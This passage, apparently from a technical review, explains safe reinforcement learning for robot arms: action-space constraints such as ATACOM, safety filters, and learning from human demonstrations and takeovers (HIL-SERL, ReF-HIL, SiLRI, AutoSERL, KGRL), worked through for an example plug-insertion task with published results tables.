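J describes how commands change the limits, and J⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels any drift ψ towards a limit, such as an obstacle coming closer. The second corrects any error c that has taken the system off the surface, with λ setting how strongly. The third uses B to convert the policy's choice u into movement along the surface. The method needs at least as many independent commands as active limits, because otherwise there may be no movement that satisfies them all.

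Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested ATACOM on the air hockey robot mentioned at the start. They wrote 21 limits for its simulated version: 14 for the joints, five to keep the mallet at the right height and inside the table, and two to keep the elbow and shoulder off the table. After training on the real robot, the policy reached the 71% success rate reported earlier, against 30% for a hand-built planner, although after 500 episodes it had performed worse than at the start. The largest breach of the limits during the evaluations was close to zero. The planner hit the puck harder, at 1.23 m/s against 0.97, because its designers had optimised it for speed.

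A separate simulation shows how much the method depends on knowing the surroundings. A simple robot had to reach a target among ten moving obstacles, using ATACOM with a hand-written controller. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which it arrived in time without a collision:

| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact speeds known | Speeds estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
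|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

With slow obstacles, knowing their speeds raises the figure from 55% to 100%. With fast ones, even perfect information isn't enough, because several obstacles can close in together and leave no safe movement. The same method can work around people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) separates what the robot controls from what it doesn't and uses a learned function to estimate distances to complicated shapes.

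In a drone simulation, ATACOM was also safer than a barrier-function filter and handled disturbances better. The researchers attribute this to ATACOM adjusting actions gradually as the robot approaches a limit, while the filter changes them only when they break its condition. That advantage may depend on tuning, because a barrier function with a gentle α also starts slowing the robot early. ATACOM's faster calculation saved only about seven minutes in five hours of training.

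### What limits do to learning

Limits help learning mainly by reducing the space the robot has to search. Hugging Face's default box extends 1 m in every direction, a volume of 8 cubic metres. An arm that visited every cubic centimetre once, at ten per second, would need more than nine days to cover it. At the same rate, it would cover the published plug box in about a minute. Real learners don't search this way, so these times only illustrate the difference in size.

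In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a standard algorithm without limits failed to learn simulated air hockey with the seven-joint arm, while ATACOM succeeded.

A safety layer can also slow movements that are safe. In the one-axis example, an arm 1 mm from the wall moves at 10% of its chosen speed, even when it is moving away. Magliano and colleagues changed ATACOM to slow only movements towards a limit. On every task with known limits, the robots learned faster than with the original ATACOM, and they generally breached the limits less often or about as often, except early in training. When the robot had to learn the limits from data, the change made no clear difference in one of two versions of a simpler air hockey task.

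Limits can also make the robot execute a different action from the one the policy outputs. Suppose the policy outputs a 0.06 radian turn of the plug and the software reduces it to 0.01. The developer has to decide which of the two actions to record for the learner.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains the options for storing an action that the filter has changed. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy must store the proposed action, which in effect makes the filter part of the robot's surroundings. Algorithms that can learn from other data, including those in SERL, may store the executed action instead and treat the filter as an expert. If the developer stores the proposal, turns of 0.02 and 0.06 radians appear to have identical results, so the learner has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Storing the executed action gives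 the learner no direct evidence about the results of its larger proposals.

Either way, the policy may keep pushing against the limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the robot jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce this by subtracting a penalty for each correction:

r′ = r − w·‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²,

where w is the penalty's weight. The penalty applies before any breach occurs, and it grows with the size of the correction. In their experiments with a small drone, training with the filter improved the final performance and reduced the jerking. For the plug, it would also make sense to scale the turning command to the permitted range. The mismatch doesn't always prevent success, as Liu and colleagues' policy passed all its tests despite its oversized turns.

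Limits can also exclude the highest-scoring solution. In two of Magliano and colleagues' tasks, a simpler air hockey robot and a drone following a target, the learner without limits scored higher by violating the limits set for the others. Developers should accept the lower score that comes with staying within the limits.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a filter changes only actions that would leave the largest possible safe set, the best policy with the filter on performs as well as the best safe policy. The proof requires every episode to start in a safe state and the same filter to stay on when the robot is in use. It doesn't show how long training takes to reach that policy.

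A workspace box is rarely that permissive. People often tilt a plug by a few degrees to find the edge of a socket. A tilt of 3 degrees is about 0.05 radians, five times what the published range allows, so the policy could never discover this technique. Developers should record which limits prevent harm and which only save time. If training stalls, they can then relax the time-saving limits without reopening the hazard analysis.

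The plug's limits could now read (the figures are illustrations):

- Position: the gripper's target stays within 4 cm of the usual starting position in each horizontal direction and goes no more than 4 mm beyond the seated depth.
- Turning: up to 3 degrees from straight and 0.5 degrees per step. This limit saves time, and the developer may relax it within the force limits.
- Approach: no more than 5 mm per second within 1 cm of the socket.
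- Force: the target stays within 4 mm of the gripper along the socket's axis and 1.5 mm across it.
- Elbow: at least 5 cm from the fence, enforced by the controller.
- Release: the gripper can't open until it has reached the seated depth.

### Does a limited action space make the skill safe?

If every permitted action is safe and the policy can choose only permitted actions, the robot is safe whatever the policy learns, and nobody has to understand the neural network. This guarantee depends on the model being right, the limits covering the hazards, and the limits staying on in use.

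A model is never exactly right. In simulated air hockey, the robot broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes even when ATACOM had an accurate model, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and followed its commands imperfectly. At one episode a minute, that is about one breach every 17 hours. Breaches were generally more common when the model overestimated the robot's top speed. For the plug, if the real stiffness is 2,500 newtons per metre instead of 2,000, a Δ of 4 mm allows 10 newtons instead of 8.

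Developers can often deal with such errors by leaving a margin. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, bounded errors in the model lead to bounded breaches of the limit. A developer who can measure the largest likely error can therefore move the limit inwards by enough to absorb it. This reduces performance, as when the air hockey robot hit the puck more slowly because its model underestimated its speed.

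Hazards missing from the list are harder to fix, because adding a margin to the listed limits doesn't protect against them. The air hockey robot's elbow is protected because someone thought to set a limit for it. A box around the gripper wouldn't stop the plug policy from letting go halfway, so the list above includes a rule for release.

Some hazards come from failing to act. If the plug jams and the arm keeps pressing gently, every action is within its limits, but the sustained push might still damage a worn socket. A rule that only forbids actions can't make the arm back off. In their Robohub article, ATACOM's developers acknowledge a related gap. The method enforces limits at each step, but a group of pursuers could still trap the robot over time. The premise that the limits cover the hazards therefore depends on the quality of the hazard analysis.

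The last premise can fail through an oversight. Hugging Face's software defaults to its 8-cubic-metre box if the configuration doesn't specify a smaller one, so a missing entry removes the tested limits without causing an error. Removing a filter is risky if the policy has come to depend on it, as with the barriers in the training setup. Adding one only after training causes trouble too. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this, their drone followed its path poorly.

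*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) keeps the protection on permanently because its robots keep learning in use. A controller that doesn't learn takes over whenever the robot's state leaves a preset safety set, and hands control back once the state returns. Because this controller acts only after the robot has crossed the set's boundary, the boundary has to lie inside the real limit by at least the stopping distance.

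For the plug, the robot can check its limits each time it starts. It compares the configuration with the one that passed the tests, then sends its controller a target just outside the box and well away from the socket. If the arm starts to move toward that target, the robot does not run the policy.

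## Demonstrations and corrections as training data

The plug policy's limits rule out most wrong movements, but the learner still has to find the right ones by chance. If random movement seats the plug once in 10,000 attempts of 30 seconds each, the first reward takes about three and a half days on average. A person can seat the plug in ten seconds, and a recording of that attempt gives the learner a rewarded example before training starts.

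### Recording a demonstration

A demonstration has to contain the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards as the robot's own attempts. The simplest way to record these is remote control. In HIL-SERL, the operator steers the gripper with a SpaceMouse, so their commands have the same form as the policy's. Twenty to thirty demonstrations of about ten seconds each take three to five minutes of robot time, plus resets. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a control device whose joints stay matched to the robot's, so the operator can take over smoothly mid-movement.

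A person can also hold the arm and guide it by hand. This gives the person a good feel for contact, but the software then has to work out which commands would have produced the movement. The cameras may record the person's hands, and the force readings may include the person's push. The third option, a script, repeats a movement exactly and needs no skilled operator, but it works only from positions its author planned for.

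With any of these methods, the person may rely on information that the policy won't have. An operator who looks straight at the socket can react to a gap that the wrist cameras don't show. The recording then contains the right movements with no visible reason for them, and the policy can't learn when to make them. Operators can avoid this by working from the policy's camera images.

### Copying, starting from a copy, or mixing

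The most direct use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to output the person's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no trial and error. But small errors take the robot into states that the person never visited, where the policy has no example to copy. If a copied policy makes such an error in 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

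More demonstrations of the same successful behavior may not help a robot that learns by copying. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot this way to flip an object in a pan, it succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. HG-DAgger, a variant of this method, runs the policy, has a person take over when it goes wrong, and adds the corrections to the training data. The corrections cover more situations, but the policy still only copies the person.

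A developer can instead use the copied policy as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The robot then succeeds occasionally from the start of training, so it receives rewards early. However, the network that estimates future reward may still be inaccurate, and its errors can make a good initial policy worse. Some methods keep the copied policy throughout training and learn adjustments to its actions, so the result depends on how good the copied policy is.

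Mixing adds demonstrations to the learner's data as experience, and the training objective does not reward the policy for resembling the person. A demonstration provides evidence that certain actions lead to success, but the policy can depart from them whenever the value network assigns other actions a higher value.

### How the mixing works

HIL-SERL mixes its data with RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, developed in simulation. RLPD works as follows:

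1. Put the demonstrations in one data store and leave a second store empty.
2. Let the robot take a step, and save the result in the second store.
3. Draw a batch of examples, half from each store.
4. For each example, calculate a target value y = r + γ·min Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. RLPD trains ten value networks by default and uses the lower estimate from two of them, picked at random, to counter overestimation.
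5. Adjust every value network to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)².
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then adjust the policy towards actions with a higher average value. A small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.
7. Return to step 2.

Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations matters most while the robot is still failing. Suppose 20 demonstrations of 50 steps each provide 1,000 steps, 20 of them rewarded, and the robot has added 20,000 steps without a success. If all the steps were stored together, a batch of 256 would contain a rewarded step only about once in every four batches. Drawing half the batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own steps gives two or three rewarded steps per batch on average. Ball and colleagues found that the exact share made little difference, and that 50% was the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance.

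RLPD's value network can greatly overestimate the value of actions that appear in neither store, and the policy then learns to favour those actions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, prevents this by keeping |Q(s, a)| below a limit set by the size of the network's final-layer weights, ‖w‖. When Ball and colleagues trained simulated robot hands with only 22 human demonstrations, removing layer normalisation stopped progress on every task.

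Some researchers have criticised the fixed mix. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) objects that random sampling ignores how useful each step is to the current policy. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* argues that a policy trained on old data can improve without continuing to train on it, which matters when the old dataset is huge. That objection is weaker here because twenty plug demonstrations are easy to keep.

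HIL-SERL adds takeovers to this scheme. When a person takes control during training, the software saves the person's steps in both stores. It saves the policy's own steps, including the mistakes that led to the takeover, only in the second store. The demonstration store therefore gains human examples from situations the policy handles badly.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo and colleagues (*Science Robotics*, 2025) trained 12 skills with HIL-SERL, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training for each skill began with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Most skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of every skill, which supports a true success rate of at least 97% for each. It also assembled a complete IKEA shelf in all 10 attempts.

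The comparison policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. The paper's results table labels them "BC", for behaviour cloning, but only the Jenga and pan-flipping policies used plain behaviour cloning. The other ten used HG-DAgger, with as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers, and averaged 54%. HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6, because discounting favours quick success while copying reproduces the person's pace.

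On three of the skills, Luo and colleagues also compared different uses of human data:

| Use of human data | Memory card | Car dashboard | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Learn adjustments to a copied policy | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Choose between copied and learned actions | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Pull the learner towards 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
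| Mix in 200 demonstrations, without takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the dashboard task, takeovers raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, even though the version without them had ten times as many demonstrations. A takeover can begin when two arms are stuck with the pins misaligned, a situation that a competent operator's demonstrations rarely include. On the flipping task, mixing in demonstrations was enough without takeovers.

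These results come from a narrow range of starting positions. For most skills, the gripper's starting position varied by 2 to 8 cm, and for three it didn't vary. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

### When a takeover teaches the wrong lesson

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates, particularly early in training. For example, suppose the policy wedges the plug against the rim of the socket, and the operator takes over and seats it 30 steps later. With γ at 0.97, a success 30 steps away is worth 0.40. If nearly all the recorded steps from that state are the operator's, the value network may learn a value close to 0.40. Under the policy's own control, the state is worth only about 0.02, because the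 policy would recover just once in 20 attempts. The network then greatly overvalues the push that wedged the plug, so the policy may repeat it.

Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, found that early interventions could slow learning. They used HIL-SERL to train a policy in simulation to fit a square nut over a peg. When an operator intervened from the first step, the success rate was no higher than 8% after 91,000 to 131,000 steps with any of three intervention styles. A run without an operator had reached 26% by 130,000 steps. When the operator began intervening after the policy had started to succeed, the success rate was 94% at 300,000 steps, compared with 90% without an operator, a difference that could be due to chance. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

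Zhao and colleagues give their operators a procedure for timing takeovers:

1. Complete the whole task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, let it continue until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, take over earlier in the next episode.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

For the plug, an operator can follow step 2 only if the force limits work. Otherwise, the operator has to take over before something breaks, whether or not that is a good moment for learning.

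### Why other groups got lower scores

Several groups have since trained HIL-SERL on their own tasks, usually to compare it with a new method. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a September paper by a different team from HIL-SERL's, tested it on five tasks with a UR5e arm. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested it on three with a Franka arm. Their results, with others, were:

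| Tested by | Task | HIL-SERL's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Plug insertion and five others | 100% on each, training until it got there |
| Ankile and colleagues | Simulated nut, narrow range of starts | 94% |
| Ankile and colleagues | Simulated nut, broad range of starts | 2% |
| Mo and colleagues | Press a bell | 98% |
| Mo and colleagues | Push a ball | 36% |
| Mo and colleagues | Move a sandbag | 16% |
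| Zhao and colleagues | Close a bin | 93% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Push a T-shaped block | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hang a decorative knot | 0% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Push a T-shaped block | 17% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Assemble gears | 7% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Unscrew a cap | 2% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Pick up and insert a plug | 0% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Route two cables | 0% |

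The plug policy failed all 60 attempts, so its true success rate was below 5% with 95% confidence, and too few trials can't explain the result. An unlucky training run could, because the 60 attempts all tested final policies and don't show how much results vary between training runs. But two separate groups got low scores on the T-shaped block, so bad luck or a faulty installation is less likely to explain the low scores in general.

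The size of the space to explore is a better explanation. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and did not restrict rotation. Their workspace for the knot was about 22,000 cubic centimetres, 36 times the size of the box published for the plug task. They say that limiting the space is crucial for HIL-SERL because its value estimates depend on the robot's own experience. Ankile and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. In their simulated nut task, HIL-SERL's success rate fell from 94% to 2% when the range of starting conditions was broader. The operator joined at a different stage in the two runs, but success on the broader task also stayed near zero without operator takeovers.

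Lighting can also affect success rates. In Zhang and colleagues' lighting test, HIL-SERL's fell to 43% for a memory card and 13% for a circuit breaker.

The plug result is harder to explain, because in HIL-SERL's original tests a policy trained on 50,000 steps picked up and inserted a USB connector with 100% success. ReF-HIL reached 90% on its plug after about 41 minutes of active training, or about 25,000 steps at ten per second. If the comparison ended soon afterwards, HIL-SERL had about half as much practice as in the original test. The policies in *ReF-HIL* also received the gripper's speed but not its position, which the original policies had, and they used a different arm and controller. The detailed settings are in a supplementary video, and no experiment in the paper separates these possible causes. The researchers also had more reason to tune their own method than HIL-SERL.

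If a robot already holds the plug within 3 cm of its usual position, its setup is close to those in which more than one group has made HIL-SERL work. A robot that must find plugs scattered across a table may not reach the 100% success rate originally reported for HIL-SERL.

### How ReF-HIL uses the same data

ReF-HIL tries to learn more from successful human attempts. It trains a separate set of value networks on those attempts and on failures that the operator has marked as unrecoverable. Their estimates set a lower bound for the main value networks, so that early failures don't cause good human actions to be severely undervalued. When a person takes over, the learner also lowers the value of up to ten of the policy's preceding actions relative to the human alternative, which counters the inflation described above.

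A "human action fence" then marks out a region around the actions people have taken in similar states. Inside it, the policy is free to pick whatever has the highest value. Outside it, the value of an action a is

Q(s, a) = B(s) − (c + ‖a − a_ref‖²),

where a_ref is the action of a policy learned from successful human data, B(s) is that action's estimated value, and c is a small fixed cost. Every action outside the fence therefore scores lower than the human-based one.

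ReF-HIL succeeded in 92 to 100% of trials across the five tasks. Without the value floor and the related corrections, its success rate on cable routing dropped from 95% to 47%. The fence helped on four tasks, but removing it on gear assembly raised the success rate from 95% to 100%. In another test, Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the human-based action even inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, the cable-routing policy succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it. Each version was run once, but the result fits HIL-SERL's finding that human data help most when the learner is free to improve on them.

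### What a demonstration specifies

A demonstration shows one acceptable way to do a task, but it doesn't show the limits of what is acceptable. If the force never exceeds 6 newtons in 20 plug demonstrations, the real limit could be 7 newtons or 70. If the operator steers around a clamp, the recording doesn't show whether touching the clamp would be dangerous or merely slow. A demonstration can't replace the hazard analysis, because it contains no examples of the harm the operator avoided.

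Mixing demonstrations into the training data also doesn't ensure that the policy will be as gentle as the operator. If the reward doesn't account for force, a rough policy that finishes sooner scores higher than a gentle one.

In the bell task in *OHP-RL*, the robot should press the bell from above because a sideways approach can tip it over, but the reward depends only on whether the bell is pressed. The operator took over when the gripper moved into unsafe positions. Policies trained without explicitly using the preferences shown by these interventions often still moved sideways near the bell. HIL-SERL's 98% success rate on this task is therefore little evidence that it approached the bell correctly.

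Each time a person takes over from the policy, Mo and colleagues save both the person's action and the action the policy had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the proposed one, but only to the extent that the value network still rates the person's action higher. The saved actions show what the person rejected but not why. The person may have taken over because the proposed action was dangerous or slow, or by mistake.

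How a learner should use a takeover also depends on why the operator took over. In a second experiment, operators moved the robot out of danger without moving it closer to its goal. On the sandbag task, the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' method, which partly copies corrections, fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Copying these corrections teaches the robot to retreat even when it should try another way forward.

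Corrections also don't show how to avoid the mistake in the first place. If the robot drops a plug and the operator picks it up, the recording shows how to recover but not how to carry the plug securely. Ankile and colleagues therefore have the operator finish the correction, return the objects to the same starting position and demonstrate the whole task. They also start new episodes from starting positions where the policy has failed before, because failures tend to cluster. In one case, 25% of the starting positions accounted for 95% of a policy's failures. On three real tasks, the full system's final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's.

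Finally, demonstrations include the operator's mistakes and faults in the equipment or software. When 20 demonstrations of equal length make up half of every batch, each accounts for 2.5% of the training data until takeovers enlarge the store. In one session run by Ankile and colleagues, a software bug flipped the gripper open or shut at the start of 56% of takeovers. A session on corrected software did just as badly, so the bug didn't cause the slow learning described earlier. But if the robot were handling a plug, the same bug could teach it to let go of it halfway through the task.

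### Learning from imperfect corrections

Zhao and colleagues developed SiLRI, published in December 2025, for operators who are reliable in some parts of a task and not in others. People tend to pick up an object in much the same way each time, but make varied and hesitant movements when hanging a knot on a small hook. SiLRI learns the average human action β(s) in each state and how widely human actions vary there, σ(s). It then requires the policy's action π(s) to satisfy

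‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ·σ(s),

where κ sets the overall tolerance. The policy must stay close to the person where people act consistently and has more freedom where they don't.

The method enforces this with a multiplier λ, like the one for average cost limits, except that λ takes a different value in each state. The policy minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)).

λ sets the weight on copying the operator relative to the weight on value. The two weights are equal when λ is 1, and copying has 23% of the total when λ is 0.3. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, so the policy relied on the operator at first and then increasingly on its own experience.

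SiLRI cut the time needed to reach 90% success by at least half compared with HIL-SERL. On the knot task, it reached a stable 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as imperfect corrections accumulated. Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Across the two operators, SiLRI averaged about 74% success, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more. Two operators are too few to show how well the method would work across a factory's workforce.

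SiLRI's main assumption is that consistent actions are good ones, which can be false. If an operator always tilts the plug the same wrong way, σ is small and the method keeps the policy close to that tilt. Wide variation can also come from two good routes, one on each side of an obstacle, whose average runs into it. Checking the recordings against the written requirements would catch the bad tilt if it loads the pins sideways.

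The plug's specification can therefore include rules for human data (the figures are illustrations):

- Recording: 20 demonstrations by remote control, with the operator watching the policy's camera images, from starts spread evenly over the permitted range.
- Checking: reject any demonstration in which the force reaches 9 newtons along the axis or 3.5 across it, or the gripper opens before the plug is seated.
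- Takeovers: let the arm fail within its limits, and take over only for a repeated error or a hazard. The operator records which of these it was.
- After a dropped or jammed plug: finish the correction, then demonstrate the whole insertion from the same start.
- Testing: no takeovers, and no attempt counts as a success if a person helped.

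## Demonstrations as limits on exploration

A recorded insertion also shows a route along which nothing went wrong. A developer can limit exploration to a region around that route and let the policy choose its actions within it.

The simplest such region is a corridor, which contains every gripper position within a distance d of the recorded path. Suppose that during the demonstration the gripper, and everything it held, stayed at least a distance c from every obstacle. If the robot stays inside the corridor and keeps the gripper at the recorded angle, the remaining clearance is at least

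c − d.

The corridor therefore prevents these collisions if d is smaller than c and the obstacles haven't moved. At the socket, however, c is zero because inserting a plug means touching the socket, so the corridor can't stop the plug from pressing too hard there.

### AutoSERL: one recording in place of an operator

Liu and colleagues built their July 2026 method, AutoSERL, around such a corridor. They first looked at why operators take over in HIL-SERL. Operators step in when the arm hovers in one place, moves steadily away from the target because of bad value estimates, has an obstacle in its way, or gets stuck close to the target.

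Before training, the developer records one demonstration and replays it to choose two points on the path. The first is a safe place to retreat to, and at the second the robot is in stable contact with the object. During training, the software does the following at each step:

1. It considers only a window of the recorded path, as long as the stretch between the two chosen points. The window starts at the beginning of the path and moves forward one recorded point per step when there is no correction.
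2. It finds the point in the window nearest to the gripper. If that point is within 2 cm, the policy carries on.
3. If the point is further away, the software compares the direction of the path with the direction from the gripper to the point. An angle of more than 90 degrees means that the point lies behind the gripper, so the software ignores it.
4. Otherwise, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 0.5 cm of the point.

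A separate check detects when the robot is stuck. If the nearest point on the whole path has moved less than 0.5 cm in 20 steps and lies between the two chosen points, the planner returns the arm to the first point and replays the recording up to the second. All guidance ends permanently once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten corrections.

Liu and colleagues argue that guiding the robot towards the path prevents collisions, because the person kept a safe distance from obstacles. This depends on how large that distance was, since one action can move the gripper 1 cm along each axis and the gripper could be 3.7 cm from the path before a correction starts. The direction test also lets the gripper leave through the front of the corridor. If the gripper is 5 cm ahead of the window and 2.5 cm to one side, the angle is about 150 degrees and the software does not correct it, so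 only the workspace box limits how far it can stray.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests on each of six tasks. The table compares its training time with the time HIL-SERL needed for the same result, and shows how SERL did with as much training as AutoSERL:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
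| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Pull open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

AutoSERL took no longer than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, and it started from one demonstration, while the other methods had 20. Its advantage came from the three hanging tasks. Liu and colleagues retrained the plug policy with five random seeds and got success rates at or near 100% each time. The method replaces the operator's takeovers, but the rewards still came from manual labels.

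These tests used fixed starting positions. In the test with starts up to 3 cm away, the software added a planned segment from the new start to the old one and left guidance on throughout training. Nobody had driven the robot along that segment, so the demonstration is no evidence that the segment was clear of obstacles.

### When guidance makes things worse

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the sliding window, the plug and USB policies took longer to reach 100% success. With the window but without the recovery mechanism, the policies did worse than SERL, which has no guidance. The researchers attribute this to the window, which can steer the robot into near-failure states that it can escape only by chance.

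When a robot is inserting a plug, the recorded path leads to the rim of the socket, where jams happen. Guidance therefore gives the robot more practice at the hard part and more chances to cause damage. The recovery mechanism takes 20 steps to detect a lack of movement, which is two seconds at ten steps per second. With the stiff controller from the hazard analysis, the force could reach 20 newtons in the first of those steps, so a force limit has to act long before recovery begins.

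When guidance never ended, performance on the drawer task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy came to rely on corrections, or that the software misclassified small movements as being stuck. Ending guidance after a success with fewer than ten corrections worked better than using a threshold of 50, which ended guidance too early.

The rule that helps learning also removes the corridor while the robot is still exploring. After that, the robot can go anywhere the workspace box and the controller allow, so the corridor can make exploration safe only during the guided part of training.

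The corridor's width also came from learning results. On the plug task, an outer threshold of 2 cm worked better than 0.5 cm or 4 cm, and an inner threshold of 0.5 cm worked better than 0.1 cm or 2 cm. But if a clamp stands 1.5 cm from the path, a 2 cm corridor is too wide, however well the robot learns in it.

### Is a faster path still safe?

The finished plug policy took 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99. Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the policy does more than imitate, and it also means the policy does something the demonstrator never did.

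If both paths are 15 cm long and the robot takes ten steps per second, the average speed rises from 1.5 to 2.8 cm per second. Impact forces rise roughly in proportion, so a 6-newton contact in the demonstration would become an 11-newton contact, above the plug's limit. If the policy instead saved time by taking a shorter route, it may have cut a corner that the person went around for a reason.

The faster path can keep the demonstration's clearance from fixed obstacles if it stays inside a suitable corridor. However, the demonstration doesn't show whether contact will still be gentle at higher speeds, because it includes contact only at the speeds the person used.

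Sometimes a robot clearly should move faster than the person who demonstrated the task. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) trains robots to find quicker solutions when competent people give inefficient demonstrations because of their control interface. Its method relies on the learned reward only in states that resemble the expert's. But a recording of someone slowed by an awkward joystick can look the same as one of someone being careful with a fragile pin. The developer has to write down which slow movements matter, then measure the finished policy's speed and force during those movements.

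### Letting the demonstrations set the width

Several demonstrations can suggest where precision matters, which a single one can't, because people tend to follow nearly the same path through a tight gap and vary more in open space. Kernelized Guided Reinforcement Learning (KGRL), a method from Padalkar's (2026) Karlsruhe dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, scales exploration according to this variation.

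KGRL first computes an average path μ and the spread σ of the demonstrations around it. At each step, the policy proposes a position ξ, and the method finds a compromise between the two. For a single position x along one axis, leaving out a term that keeps the numbers small, it minimises

(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + (β/2)(x − ξ)²,

where β sets how much the proposal counts. The solution is

x = μ + w(ξ − μ), with w = βσ²/(1 + βσ²).

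If β is 1 per square millimetre and a proposal is 5 mm from the average path, the robot moves 4.5 mm off the path where the demonstrations spread by 3 mm (w = 0.9), but only 0.4 mm where they spread by 0.3 mm (w = 0.08). The full method adjusts a whole stretch of path at once and keeps it smooth with a kernel, a function that ties neighbouring points together. It also enforces hard limits that the developer writes as linear inequalities.

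Padalkar tested KGRL on a BNC connector, a cable connector that locks with a twist. A person guided the arm through the task by hand five times. Copying the average path failed because it didn't account for contact or for small errors in the arm's position. With KGRL and hard limits of ±2 mm along each horizontal axis, the robot learned the task in about 45 episodes.

The reward included a penalty of 0.01 times the squared force at each step, so pressing with 10 newtons reduced the reward by 1 point per step. A detected collision reduced it by 50 points, and success added 60. The contact force fell as training progressed.

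In simulation, Padalkar compared KGRL with methods that learn adjustments to the average path using equal noise everywhere. The robot had to pass through a narrow gap and stay out of a forbidden zone. KGRL never hit the walls or entered the zone. One comparison method often hit the walls and entered the zone, while another avoided both only because its developer had written limits for the walls by hand. KGRL needed a written limit for the zone, but it didn't need one for the walls because the nine demonstrations hardly varied in the gap.

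In the same experiment, Padalkar placed an obstacle on the average path after recording the demonstrations. Variation between the demonstrations therefore couldn't reveal the obstacle, and following them closely would have led the robot straight into it. The robot had to learn to avoid the obstacle from a penalty.

The spread is also hard to estimate from a few recordings. With five demonstrations and normally distributed positions, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Padalkar acknowledges that demonstrations may not contain a suitable exploration strategy and suggests adjusting the spread by hand when they don't.

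KGRL's random proposals also made the arm jerk from one path to another. A later version, sKGRL, adds the last ten measured positions to the path with almost no permitted variation, so each new path has to continue smoothly from where the arm is. This reduced jerk by orders of magnitude, which helps protect the arm, and the robot learned the connector task in 44 episodes, compared with 42 for KGRL. But the smoother policy reacted more slowly to contact and ended up worse at limiting forces that can damage the connector.

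### Learning the limits from examples

Padalkar still wrote the hard limits by hand, but other researchers have tried to learn them. Englert and Toussaint's *Combined Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation Skills* (2016) started with one demonstration of a robot opening a door. The robot then varied where it held the handle and how wide it opened its fingers. A statistical model predicted the region of settings that would succeed, and the robot tried settings that looked better inside that region or were uncertain at its edge. Englert and Toussaint call this exploration "secure", but 14 of the 40 trials failed. A failure meant that the door didn't open, which may be harmless.

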